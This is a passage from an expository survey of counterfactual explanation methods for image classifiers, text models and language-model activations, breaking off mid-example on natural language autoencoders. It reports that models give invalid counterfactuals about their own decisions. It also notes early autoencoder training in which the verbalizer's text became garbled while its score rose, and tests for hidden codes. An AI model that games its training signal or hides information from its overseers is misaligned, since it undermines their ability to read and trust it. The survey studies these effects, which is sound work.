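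Both masks move as the face changes. The FID was 0.71 with the moving masks and 4.21 with a mask fixed from the start. Nearly every label flipped in both cases. The whole procedure ran more than 30 times as fast as DiME.

MaskDiME also worked on a harder task, turning brown horses into zebras for a classifier with 1,000 classes. It flipped 99.7% of the labels, while DiME flipped none. Its images were less realistic than those of RCSB, a rival method that flipped 94.7%.

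FID scores are biased in favor of methods that keep most of the original photograph's pixels, because most of the edited image is then real. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this bias. A variant of FID compares the edited faces with photographs of other people. On this variant, MaskDiME scores 3.29 and DiME 4.89, a much smaller gap than the one between their standard FID scores of 0.71 and 3.17.

A mask also limits which cues the explanation can reveal. Suppose the mole network relied on a slight yellow cast over the whole photograph, caused by the lamp in one clinic. An edit confined to 5% of the pixels could not remove the cast, so it would have to flip the label by changing something else the network responds to in that area. A local edit that flips the label is therefore not evidence that the original prediction relied on a local cue.

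### Changing a named concept inside the generator

With gradient guidance, the classifier determines what changes in the image, and the viewer has to name the change. C-VCE, by Oueslati and colleagues, instead lets the user choose a named concept to change. Its denoiser compresses the noisy image and then expands it again, and a layer at the narrowest point predicts concepts such as "smiling" or "young", as in a concept bottleneck model. The user changes "smiling" from 0 to 1, and the denoiser continues with the new value.

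To strengthen the effect, the method predicts the noise twice, with the altered concepts c′ and with the concepts it finds in the image itself, and exaggerates the difference:

ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε̂(c′) − w · ε̂

The method uses w = 3. As in MaskDiME, a mask based on a classifier's gradient limits where the image can be edited, and outside the mask the method pulls the image back towards the original.

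One test compared C-VCE with L-DVCE, which uses classifier guidance, on adding smiles to faces. The average pixel changed 31% less with C-VCE, and a face detector failed on 2.4% of its images, compared with 3.8% for L-DVCE. C-VCE's rate of successful flips was slightly lower, 97.9% against 99.8%, although according to the paper's abstract it "matches or improves" that rate.

We learn little from seeing a smile classifier predict "smiling" after someone adds a smile. The face tests in MaskDiME have the same limitation. They show that a method can make the expected edit, which is necessary, but an explanation is most valuable when the classifier relies on something nobody expected.

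In a more informative C-VCE experiment, Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to women's faces with both methods, a combination that hardly occurs in the training photographs. L-DVCE flipped the beard label in 74.8% of cases, but the facial hair looked pasted on. C-VCE flipped it in 1.3%, because its generator mostly left the beard out. The researchers regard this as a strength of C-VCE, since its images stay within what the data contain.

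C-VCE's edits follow the correlations in its generator's training data, which looks like a weakness in a method for explaining a classifier. When the target is "male", for instance, C-VCE removes makeup but keeps long hair, because the training photographs include men with long hair. This edit doesn't show whether the classifier relies on makeup. C-VCE also doesn't show whether the classifier can recognise a beard on a woman, while L-DVCE's pictures give a fairly clear answer even though they are unconvincing.

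### Whether a better-looking image explains more

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, argue that the field has confused explanation with image editing. They consider an ugly counterfactual that correctly shows which features the classifier uses more useful than a polished one that doesn't. They want each image to have several different counterfactuals that reflect the features the classifier depends on most and change only a few features at a time.

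The mole network shows how a realistic image could mislead. Suppose the network relies mostly on rulers and a little on borders, and the generator was trained on photographs without rulers. The doctor asks what would turn "benign" into "malignant". The gradient points towards adding a ruler, but the generator can't draw one and produces a ragged border instead. If the border is ragged enough, the label flips, and the doctor gets a valid, realistic image that doesn't reveal the network's reliance on rulers, the flaw she most needed to find. The beards missing from C-VCE's images show that generators can block a change in this way, although in that experiment the label usually stayed the same, which made the failure noticeable.

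Bender and colleagues tested explanations against a known flaw by adding a small copyright tag to photographs of faces, mostly smiling ones, and training a classifier that came to rely on the tag. They counted how many counterfactuals flipped the classifier's label, and how many of those also flipped the label of a second network, trained to imitate the first from different starting weights. A counterfactual that flips only the first network's label probably exploits a quirk of that network's weights.

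They also measured whether the counterfactuals helped repair the classifier. A simulated user, who knew the right answers, picked out the counterfactuals that had changed only the shortcut. The researchers then added these to the training data with their original labels and retrained the classifier. The gain is the share of the classifier's errors that retraining removed. SCE is the researchers' own method. ACE is a diffusion method, unrelated to the concept-finding method of the same name.

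| Method | Labels flipped | Flips that also work on the imitation | Gain after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 37.8% |
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| FastDiME (a faster DiME) | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.3% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 69.6% |

DiME flipped almost as many labels as SCE, but few of its flips carried over and they were nearly useless for repairing the classifier. The methods differed even more on tissue images in which all the malignant samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another. DiME flipped 93% of the labels there, but retraining on its images made the classifier slightly worse. SCE flipped 53%, but every flip carried over and the gain from retraining was 22%. A high flip rate is therefore a poor guide to whether counterfactuals reveal anything. On a smile classifier with no planted tag, ACE did better than SCE on both flips and carry-over,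 so the older methods seem to do well mainly when the classifier relies on the expected cue.

SCE differs from them in three ways. It follows the gradient of a smoothed imitation of the classifier, so small irregularities in the original don't divert the search. After every step, it restores the parts of the image that did not need to change. Once it has found one counterfactual, it blocks the changes used there, so the next one has to flip the label differently. For a classifier of blond hair, one counterfactual darkened the hair and another altered features associated with men and women, which showed two dependencies where a single image would have shown only one.

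However, the experiments suggest that realism matters for more than appearance. On artificial images of squares, when the researchers removed only the diffusion model from SCE, the share of flips that carried over fell from 96% to 41%, and the gain fell from 93% to 33%. An explanation needs a generator to filter out adversarial changes, but that generator must be able to draw whatever the classifier uses. The doctor can check this in advance for any cue she already suspects, such as rulers. She would pass photographs with rulers through the noising and denoising steps without guidance, and see whether the rulers and the labels are preserved.

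The repair test also assumes that the user always recognises which change was the shortcut. A real user might miss a slight change in the corner of a face image.

### Separate directions and faster edits

SCE is slow because each counterfactual requires repeated gradients through the whole diffusion model. It produced about one every 50 seconds on a powerful graphics processor. DiDAE, the method in Bender and Morik's *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026), avoids these gradients. It runs an image through a large pretrained model such as CLIP, changes the resulting list of numbers, z, along one direction, and uses a diffusion model to generate the image that corresponds to the new list. A second code, which stays fixed, holds details such as the background and texture.

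The directions are perpendicular, so a step along one doesn't change the amounts of the others. If labels are available, the method rotates the axes to match them as closely as possible. If not, it uses the directions in which the data vary most, and users have to work out what each direction means from the edited images. On the images of squares, this cleanly separated the brightness of the square from that of the background, but it mixed horizontal and vertical position.

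To explain a particular classifier, DiDAE first fits a linear approximation to it, with score w · z. For a direction v, it then takes exactly the step that reverses the score:

z′ = z − 2 · (w · z) / (w · v) · v

Suppose the score for "blond" is 2, and one unit of v, which represents hair colour, raises it by 0.5. The step is then −8 units, and the new score is −2. If one unit of another direction raised the score by only 0.01, the step would be −400 units, far beyond the range where the decoder could produce a sensible image. A very long step therefore means that the classifier hardly uses that direction.

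DiDAE is fast but less reliable than SCE. Bender and Morik counted the counterfactuals that flipped the predictions of both the classifier and an imitation of it. For the blond-hair classifier, SCE succeeded in 92% of cases and DiDAE in 42%. They call SCE's overall lead slight, which fits the gain from retraining (23.4% against 20.4%) much better than these success rates. They suggest that DiDAE falls short partly because some steps leave the range the decoder can handle. DiDAE still did better than DiME, ACE and FastDiME, none of which exceeded 27%.

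Classifiers, datasets and measures differ between papers, so the figures in the next table can be compared only within a row. In each pair, the first number is for the method named first.

| Methods and task | Successful flips | Image quality (lower is better) | Size of edit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaskDiME and DiME, smile | 100% and 97.2% | 0.71 and 3.17 (FID) | 2.8 and 3.7 facial attributes changed | over 30 times faster |
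| C-VCE and L-DVCE, smile | 97.9% and 99.8% | 11.42 and 11.65 (FID variant) | 0.016 and 0.023 average pixel change | – |
| DiDAE and SCE, blond hair | 42% and 92%, confirmed on an imitation | – | – | 12 and 0.02 images per second |

A doctor with one puzzling photograph can wait 50 seconds, and should probably prefer the more reliable method. That is too slow for retraining a classifier on many thousands of counterfactuals, where the faster method may do nearly as well. Agreement with an imitation rules out flips that depend on one set of weights, but it doesn't rule out all adversarial changes, because some carry over between networks, as they did in the attack on the mole classifier.

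### Editing a whole tissue slide

Pathologists diagnose cancer from scanned tissue slides that can contain billions of pixels. The evidence is often a texture spread over much of the slide, so a map of the important areas may highlight nearly everything. *SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026) renders counterfactuals for classifiers of such slides. The classifiers divide a slide into small square tiles and turn each tile into 1,536 numbers with a pretrained pathology model. They average these numbers across tiles, using weights, called attention, that are larger for tiles that matter more for the label.

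SCALE then works as follows:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on 141 million tiles from 10,484 slides, which gives 12,288 candidate concepts.
2. Choose the concept that is most typical of the desired label compared with the present one.
3. Take the ten tiles that activate this concept most, and average their activations across all 12,288 units to get a prototype.
4. In the tiles with the most attention, move the activations 90% of the way to the prototype, decode them, and blend a tenth of the result into the tile's original 1,536 numbers.
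5. Have a diffusion model draw new tissue from these numbers in overlapping windows, so that neighbouring tiles fit together.
6. Run the edited tiles through the pathology model again, and the whole slide through the original classifier.

The last step tests validity. The researchers applied the method to 134 slides and nine label changes. The classifier's response depended heavily on the task. For colon tissue, editing about 6% of the tiles raised the average probability of "tumour" to nearly 1. For one change between grades of prostate cancer, editing about 1% of the tiles was enough to raise the probability above 0.9.

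In head-and-neck tumours, changing half the tiles was enough for the classifier to label virus-positive tumours as virus-negative with a probability near 1. When virus-negative tumours were edited to appear virus-positive, the probability reached only about 0.7, even after every tile had changed. The classifier's virus-positive label may depend partly on something the chosen concept doesn't include.

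Six pathologists then judged 30 cases, with two pathologists per case, without knowing which method had produced which image. In 55 of the 60 judgements, they rated SCALE's image as more plausible than both of the images from simplified versions of SCALE, one that changed a single SAE unit and one that drew each window independently. This shows that SCALE's components help, but not that it beats other groups' methods. In 58 of the 60 judgements, they found the edited image more typical of the desired label than the original image. This matters because the same pathology model supplies the numbers for drawing the tiles and for classifying them, so a generator could in principle produce the desired classification with patterns that no pathologist would notice.

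The edits are not the smallest possible, though. In one kidney sample, moving the activations 40% of the way to the prototype raised the probability of the desired label from 0.02 to 0.999, so the usual 90% goes well past the point where the label flips. Each edit may also change more than its name suggests. Qin and colleagues use the full prototype because changing one unit often distorted the tissue, but an average of ten tiles includes everything those tiles have in common, such as, possibly, the way one laboratory stains its samples. Standardising the colours made no meaningful difference, so staining is a less likely problem, but the tiles may share other features unrelated to the concept.

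The study reports no shortcut in any of the classifiers, but its design would not easily reveal one. The method selects a concept associated with the desired label and confirms that the classifier responds to it. Editing the same tiles with unrelated concepts would show whether the classifier responds specifically to that tissue structure or to almost any edit.

### Asking physicians what changed

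The study of retinal images mentioned earlier, *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful*, proposes showing its counterfactuals to patients. Someone with diabetic eye disease might see how their own retina would look after good or poor blood sugar control. This use treats the image as a forecast, but a counterfactual shows what would lead a classifier to a different label today. A classifier trained on other people's eyes doesn't predict how one patient's retina will look in five years, and a more convincing image makes it easier for a patient to assume that it does.

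SCALE's pathologists judged a change that the software had already chosen, whereas the physicians who described altered skin images for DeGrave and colleagues had to find the change themselves. Having physicians find the change requires no list of concepts, so it can reveal a cue that nobody thought to include, such as a ruler or the colour of the surrounding skin. It works only for changes that the generator can draw and physicians can put into words. If two features change together, as a mole's darkness and border might, physicians will probably report both, and researchers will need a further test to establish which one the classifier uses.

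## Turning a concept change into an edited text

Physicians who compare two versions of a skin photograph may miss the change or describe the wrong one. When two texts are compared, software can list every word that differs, and the reader already knows what the words mean. Concepts are still difficult to handle in text because they rarely correspond to a single word.

Suppose a restaurant review reads, "The waiter ignored us for half an hour, but the pasta was superb." To test whether a rating model responds to the complaint about service, one might turn it into praise, as in "The waiter looked after us all evening, and the pasta was superb." This edit changes the verb and the length of time, and it replaces "but" with "and" because "but" makes no sense between two compliments. Other languages can require more changes. In Spanish, making a tired programmer female turns "el programador cansado"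 into "la programadora cansada", which changes every word. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) warns that changing the gender of only one word may make a sentence ungrammatical, so its algorithm works through the sentence's whole grammatical tree.

A careless edit can ruin the test. *Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) tests whether medical language models change their answers to exam questions when the patient's race and sex change. The software put a fixed phrase in front of each question, and one question ended up describing its patient as both a 45-year-old white man and a 25-year-old woman in the same ungrammatical sentence. The model's answer changed, but the cause could have been race, sex, age or the nonsensical sentence. The paper's totals are also unclear, since it reports that 20.3% of answers changed overall while its rates for the six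 models average 36%.

### Editing a representation and decoding it

Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, leave the choice of words to a decoder. Their method resembles adding a concept vector to the code of an X-ray, and they tried it on short biographies from the internet:

1. An encoder turns the biography into a list of numbers, which is the average of the numbers for its words.
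2. An edit changes the gender in that list. One edit, MiMiC, shifts and rescales the lists for men's biographies until their average and spread match those for women's.
3. A language model writes a first guess at a text that would produce the edited list. The method encodes the guess, measures how far it is from the target, and gives the difference to a second model, which corrects the text. This repeats up to 20 times.

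One original biography describes Barry Wax, a lawyer who represents clients in Florida on a variety of issues, appeared in the Super Lawyers list for 2017–2018, and is admitted to practise before the state's courts. The version edited from male to female describes a "Ms. Wax" who was selected by "her peers" in 2016 and works on employment, real estate, bankruptcy and family law. It omits her admission to the courts. A stronger version of the edit, MiMiC+, produced a "Ms. Barry" who practises only family law, including child custody.

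The MiMiC edit usually changed the gender as intended. Annotators judged 10% of a sample of men's biographies to be about women before the edit and 86% afterwards. For women's biographies, the share judged to be about men rose from 3% to 82%.

Avitan and colleagues' edits probably made the grammar slightly worse. For the edit from female to male, annotators preferred the original's grammar in 37 judgements and the edited text's in 6, with 57 ties. The original also came out ahead in the other five comparisons. Avitan and colleagues conclude that the edits did not make the grammar worse because annotators never preferred the original significantly more than half the time, but they counted every tie against the original.

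Deleting a concept was harder to express in words than changing it, because the text still needs something in its place. Another edit, LEACE, removes gender from the list so that no linear classifier can recover it. After this edit, annotators judged 66% of the women's biographies and 64% of the men's to be about men. The nearly equal shares suggest that the edit worked and that the decoder, which had to write "he" or "she", usually wrote "he".

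### What else changed in the biographies

The decoder causes some of the unwanted changes. Even without an edit, it often altered numbers and places, and it made the writing more predictable. A profession classifier trained on the decoded texts was right 81.5% of the time, compared with 86.4% for one trained on the originals. The edited text should therefore be compared with the same text decoded without an edit, as well as with the original.

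Decoded without an edit, one biography describes a Dr. Ahn as certified by the American Board of Pediatrics. After the edit from male to female, her certification comes from the American Academy of Nurse Practitioners. In doctors' biographies, this edit often changed "Dr." to "Ms.", while edits from female to male made words such as "developer" and "managers" more frequent.

These changes show that the encoder associates gender with occupation, but they can mislead anyone trying to explain a separate hiring model. If that model labels the first version "physician" and the second "nurse", the reader might conclude that it discriminates against women, when it may only have responded to the change in certifying body. Measuring the causal concept effect of gender requires holding fixed everything that gender doesn't cause, including where the doctor qualified.

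The same texts can still help repair a classifier. When Avitan and colleagues added MiMiC+ biographies to the training data of a profession classifier, a measure of how unequally it recognised men and women in the same profession fell from 14.3 to 10.6. Removing pronouns and other explicit signs of gender lowered it only to 11.2. Although MiMiC+ improved fairness the most, it also produced the most stereotyped biographies, so it was probably the least suitable edit for explaining a single decision.

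### Regenerating a sentence with the same luck

In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) take a sentence that a language model wrote and ask what the model would have written if someone had edited it first. Running the edited model on the same opening words doesn't answer this, because a language model chooses each token partly at random, so even the unedited model would write something different the second time.

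Their solution is to separate the model's scores from its luck. The model gives every possible next word a score, and software normally converts the scores into probabilities and draws a word. The *Gumbel-max trick* gives exactly the same probabilities in another way. It adds a separate random number to each score and picks the word with the highest total:

chosen word = the word with the largest (score + noise)

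The noise must follow a Gumbel distribution, which one can sample by drawing a number r between 0 and 1 and calculating −ln(−ln r). To get a counterfactual, one changes the scores and keeps the noise.

Suppose the text so far is "The Louvre is in" and the next word can only be Paris or Rome. The model scores Paris at 2 and Rome at 1, so it writes Paris 73% of the time. This time the noise is 0.37 for Paris and 0.92 for Rome.

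| Model | Paris | Rome | Word written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 + 0.37 = 2.37 | 1.0 + 0.92 = 1.92 | Paris |
| After a weak edit | 1.9 + 0.37 = 2.27 | 1.1 + 0.92 = 2.02 | Paris |
| After a strong edit | 1.0 + 0.37 = 1.37 | 2.0 + 0.92 = 2.92 | Rome |

With fresh noise, the original model would have written Rome 27% of the time, so an observer might have attributed a chance change to the edit. Fixing the noise prevents this, because the word can then change only if the edit raises the new word's score relative to the old one's.

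For an existing sentence, nobody recorded the noise, but the sentence limits what it can have been. If the model wrote Paris, the total for Paris must have been the highest. The method first draws the total for Paris from a Gumbel distribution shifted by ln(e² + e¹), or 2.31. It then draws a total for Rome from a Gumbel distribution shifted by Rome's score, keeping only values below the total for Paris. Subtracting the scores, 2 for Paris and 1 for Rome, from the totals leaves the noise. If the totals are 2.8 and 1.5, the noise is 0.8 for Paris and 0.5 for Rome. Another draw would give different noise that fits the sentence equally well, so one sentence can have several counterfactuals.

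The probabilities don't require the Gumbel method. One could also lay the words' probabilities end to end on a line and pick the word at a random point. The model would write each word just as often, but which word replaces Paris after an edit could depend on the arbitrary order of the words. Ravfogel and colleagues prefer the Gumbel method because it avoids this dependence, but they acknowledge that other mechanisms do too, so their counterfactuals are partly a matter of convention.

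### Narrow edits with wide effects

Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to check edits meant to be narrow. One editing technique, MEMIT, changes a few of a model's weights to replace a single fact. They used it to change the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome in one copy of GPT2-XL, an older language model, and the koala's habitat from Australia to New Zealand in another. They also steered models towards honesty or towards text about women, and compared LLaMA3-8b with the version its developers trained to follow instructions.

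For each edit, the original model continued the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences for up to 25 tokens, and the counterfactual continuation was then generated. Few of these sentences should have been related to the edit, so the ideal result was no change. MEMIT came closest, with an edit distance of 10–15% between the two versions. Even so, the koala edit changed where the text said a moth was found, from Mexico and Central America to Switzerland and Italy. Steering towards honesty changed which album the text said an unnamed song was from.

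Part of this distance arises because language models choose each word based on the words before it, so one changed word can lead to further changes. The noise is also tied to positions in the sentence. If the edited model inserts an extra word, each later word is sampled with the noise that the original sentence used for the word after it. Many differences between two versions can therefore come from a single changed token, and edit distance alone doesn't show how many separate things the edit affected.

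The results were also mixed for sentences about the Louvre itself. Of 75 counterfactuals to sentences that placed it in Paris, 54.6% mentioned Rome and 45.4% still mentioned Paris. Other details changed along with the city. In one sentence, the founder changed from Bernard le Gendre in 1308 to Pope Hadrian in 1108. Ravfogel and colleagues treat such changes as a failure to be minimal, which seems too strict here, since a museum in medieval Rome might well have been founded by a pope. A second change is a consequence rather than a side effect if the first would have caused it, and we can't tell from the text whether it would.

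A later paper, *Gumbel Machine* (2026), applies recovered noise to student writing and uses it to adjust how similar a new text is to a reference text. This could help produce closer counterfactuals, but a similar text may still change things that should have stayed the same.

### Rewriting the text or finding a match

The easiest way to edit a text today is to ask a language model to do it. For the restaurant review, we would ask it to turn the complaint about service into praise and leave the food, prices and atmosphere as they are. We would then run the rating model on both versions. If the rating goes from two stars to four, the estimated effect of service in this review is two stars. *Gumbel Machine* cites several papers, including a 2023 paper by Gat and colleagues, that use language models to write counterfactuals, either to explain other models or to add to their training data.

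The rewriting model needs no access to the rating model's activations, and it can make small adjustments, such as changing "but" to "and", without being told to. It can also change more than the requested concept. For example, an added cheerful sentence about the waiter may make the whole review sound warmer, and the tone may affect the rating. The instruction has to name the concepts that should stay fixed, so any concept the analyst didn't think of can still change.

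Matching uses an existing text instead of writing a new one. Given a review with bad service and good food, software searches a collection for a review with good service, equally good food and similar prices, and compares the two ratings. The search takes little computation once someone has labelled the collection, and a person wrote every text in it. However, the two reviews may differ in other ways that could affect the rating, such as longer sentences or the mention of a birthday. Averaging over several matches reduces the effect of chance differences but not of systematic ones, for instance if the matched restaurants with good service still tend to be more expensive.

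The rewritten version is easier to use for someone who wants to know why a model rejected her text, because it is still recognisably hers. Matching makes more sense when an analyst wants the average effect of a concept over thousands of texts. Researchers can check both kinds of estimate against datasets such as CEBaB, in which people edited restaurant reviews one aspect at a time.

### Models that write their own counterfactuals

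When the model to explain is a language model, a user can ask it what would have changed its answer. A clinician might be told that the model would have predicted a low risk of heart disease if the patient's blood pressure had been 110 instead of 135. This answer takes almost no compute and sounds authoritative, but the model generates it like any other text, without searching over its own decisions.

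Checking such answers requires knowing the true smallest change, which is practically impossible to find for free text. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) therefore used small tables that could be turned into sentences. In one task, the model predicted from a person's age and level of education whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers asked the model for a prediction on all 1,920 possible combinations, so they could look up the nearest case with the other prediction. Two similar tasks concerned house prices and heart disease.

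They then used two prompts to ask seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, for counterfactuals. One prompt asked for any change that would flip the prediction, and the other asked for the smallest such change and explained how to measure it. They tested each reply in a new session, where the model could not see its earlier answer.

When the models weren't asked for a small change, nearly all their counterfactuals were valid, but they were of little use because they changed the inputs much more than necessary. For example, o3 flipped its own prediction every time, but overshot the nearest valid case by 16% of the full range on the income task, 42% on house prices and 50% on heart disease. In 46% of the cases where it had to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house allowed, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors.

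When the prompt asked for the smallest change, average validity on the income task fell from 97.1% to 36.3%. Only about 40% of o3's counterfactuals were now valid, though those were within about 2% of the nearest valid case. Across all models and tasks, the share that exactly matched a smallest valid change rose from 2.9% to 14.9%, and no model got above 32% on any task. An invalid counterfactual is more dangerous than a valid one that changes more than necessary. "At 130 I would have said low risk" sounds precise, and the clinician can't tell that it is false without running the model again.

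Mayne and colleagues considered several explanations for this pattern. It remained when they used other distance measures, including the weighted absolute distance that Wachter and colleagues proposed, and when they reworded the request 20 times. The models can also calculate the distance reliably. An unstable boundary doesn't explain the failures either, at least for Llama 3.3 70B on the income task, where 91.4% of the failed counterfactuals failed under all 50 wordings of the prediction question. The remaining explanation is that the models are poor at predicting their own answers.

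### Reviews and medical exams

Two studies from September 2026 repeat the exercise with ordinary text. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families on classifying film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each model classified a text, made minimal edits to flip its own label, and classified the edited text.

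Larger models succeeded much more often. On the reviews, the smallest LLaMA model flipped its label 4% of the time and the largest 89%, compared with 12% and 87% for Qwen. Across both tasks, the rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, saw no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its success. The two results are compatible, because the smallest model Mayne and colleagues tested had 27 billion parameters, and most of the improvement in the later study came below that size.

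The large models succeeded so often, even though the prompt asked for minimal edits, probably because Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text survived, not how far the edit went past the nearest point where the classification flips. In their sample prompt, "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". The edit replaces every criticism with praise, so the reader can't tell whether removing "dull" would have been enough. A blood pressure value can change by one unit and stay just short of the boundary, but replacing the single word "dull" with "engaging" changes the meaning a lot.

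Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the model to list the words behind its decision before editing them. The edits then usually stayed closer to the original and overlapped more with passages that people had marked as evidence. The researchers say that listing the words first made the explanations less faithful, but their results are mixed. Compared with the plain prompt, the flip rate rose in 11 of 20 settings and fell in the other 9, which include both tasks for each of the three largest Qwen models. Overlap with human evidence is also a doubtful measure of faithfulness, since a faithful explanation should include an irrelevant word if the model relied on it.

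The clinical audit by Deb Purkayastha and colleagues used a harder task. Six models each answered 150 questions from a medical licensing exam and then had to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make a specified different option correct. In one success, the question asked for a dose of heparin, a blood thinner, for a man weighing 50 kg. MedGemma 27B, a medical model, doubled his weight, which raised the correct dose from 1,500 to 3,000 units. In one failure, GPT-4o mini changed a man with bowel disease into a woman, which didn't change the answer.

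Only 228 of the 900 attempts were valid. The most common failure was a change that left the answer the same (385 attempts), and another 175 attempts changed more of the case than necessary. Models that answered the medical questions well did not always produce valid counterfactuals. MedGemma answered 87.1% of the questions correctly and produced valid counterfactuals 63.3% of the time, while a DeepSeek model answered 81.6% correctly but produced valid counterfactuals only 10.0% of the time.

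| Study and task | Request | Valid counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues, income | any change | 97.1% |
| Mayne and colleagues, income | smallest change | 36.3% |
| Kalyvas and colleagues, film reviews, largest model in each family | minimal edit | 87% and 89% |
| Deb Purkayastha and colleagues, medical exam | smallest realistic change to a set answer | 25.3% |

The last figure is partly a result of the design. The target was the first option that differed from the model's answer, and no plausible edit would make some options correct. In the heparin question, one option is 30 units, which would be right for a patient weighing 1 kg. The audit also required changes to be plausible and limited in scope, which the other studies did not. GPT-4o mini judged the plausibility of 837 of the 900 attempts, though it was one of the six models under test, and no clinician checked its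 judgments. The models also answered with some randomness, so a few flips may be due to chance, which the Gumbel method removes.

All three studies support running the model on a counterfactual it wrote before believing it. They also suggest that models misjudge how much they need to change, sometimes changing too much and sometimes too little. None of the studies tested the strongest models of 2026, which may predict their own answers better. Every task had a short list of possible answers, so the results don't show what happens when a model explains a letter or a treatment plan that it wrote. The measures also apply to whole edits, so a model could do well on them by flipping its label with a small edit and still name the wrong concept as the reason.

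### Accepting an edited text

Suppose a hiring model labels Dr. Ahn's original biography "physician" and the edited version "nurse", and someone cites this as evidence that the model responds to gender. Three checks would show whether this is good evidence.

1. The answer flips on a rerun. The original model should read the edited text in a new session, several times if it answers at random. If a decoder produced the text, the model should also read the version decoded without an edit. If that version gets the label "nurse" too, the decoder is responsible.
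2. The named concept changed. Readers who don't know the purpose of the edit should say whether the biography is about a man or a woman. A language model can do this for large numbers of texts, but it shouldn't be the one that wrote them.
3. The other concepts did not change. The analyst should list in advance what else could matter, such as qualifications, workplace and length, and compare the two versions word by word. She can then undo each stray change and run the model again. If restoring "American Board of Pediatrics" brings back the label "physician" while "she" stays in place, this edit gives no evidence that changing the gender alone would change the label.

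## Editing concepts inside a language model

Dr. Ahn's biography showed how hard it is to change a person's gender in a text without changing anything else. Someone with access to the model's activations can instead keep the text fixed and change what the model represents as it processes the text. Such an activation edit tests what the model would have done with the same prompt if it had represented something else.

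Changing a language model's prompt and editing its activations test different counterfactuals. Let h(x) be the activations that prompt x produces at some layer, and g the rest of the network. Changing the prompt to x′ gives g(h(x′)), while an activation edit gives g(h(x) + δ). The two outputs are guaranteed to match only if δ reproduces everything that the new prompt would have changed. This is a lot to reproduce because the model has a separate activation for every token at every layer, and it can still use information from the original text at any unedited position.

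In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) give an example in which editing a concept inside the model and changing the input have different effects. They gave their company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. When asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish, although it would presumably have written French if the passage had been in French. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, however, the same edit changed the answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo.

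Editing a prompt can also fail to change the concept it was meant to change. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered an English message in Russian. The model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne" in the message. Its activations seemed to represent a Russian-speaking user before it reached that word. Fixing this by editing the prompt requires guessing which words led the model to represent such a user, whereas an activation edit can target that representation directly.

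### Removing, adding and clamping SAE units

The units of a sparse autoencoder offer a simple way to make such edits. If a unit has the value z and the decoder direction d, and the analyst wants it to have the value c, the new activation is

a′ = a + (c − z)d

Setting c to 0 removes the concept, and setting c above z strengthens it. *Clamping* holds the unit at the same c for every token. The formula adds only the difference to the original activation, because replacing the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction would also discard whatever the SAE failed to rebuild. That loss alone could change the output.

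Suppose a unit for rude service has the value 2 at "ignored" in the restaurant review and 0 at the words about the pasta. Removing the concept changes the activation only at "ignored". Clamping the unit to 2 leaves the activation at "ignored" unchanged but adds the concept of rude service at every word about the pasta, so the model may treat the whole review as a complaint about the waiter.

Strong edits have worse side effects. If the unit never goes above 5 on real text, clamping it to 50 produces activations unlike any that the later layers received in training. Those layers have to extrapolate, as an image network does on an adversarial example, and the model may repeat itself or write nonsense. A lower rating would then be weak evidence that service affects the rating. Weak or narrow edits can hide a concept's effect. A second unit, say for slow waiters, may stay on after the analyst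 removes the first, so an unchanged rating doesn't show that service has no effect.

It therefore makes sense to try several strengths, check that the text is still coherent at each one, and compare the edit with random directions, as for a concept vector.

### Describing an activation in words

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, replaces the list of units with ordinary text. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and describes the activation in up to about 500 tokens. The *reconstructor* approximates the original activation from the description alone.

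If h is the activation and ĥ the reconstruction, the reconstruction loss is the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². To make the result easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. The FVE is 0 for a reconstructor that always outputs the average and 1 for a perfect one. The NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, so their squared error was 20–40% of that from always outputting the average.

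The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of an activation, and training favours those that lead to a smaller error. The loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The researchers therefore first train both models on summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking at a given point in a text. This step alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the information seems to be in their meaning, not in a hidden code.

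### From a rabbit to a mouse

An analyst can edit such a description and turn it back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus 4.6 completed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit several times. They changed the plan as follows:

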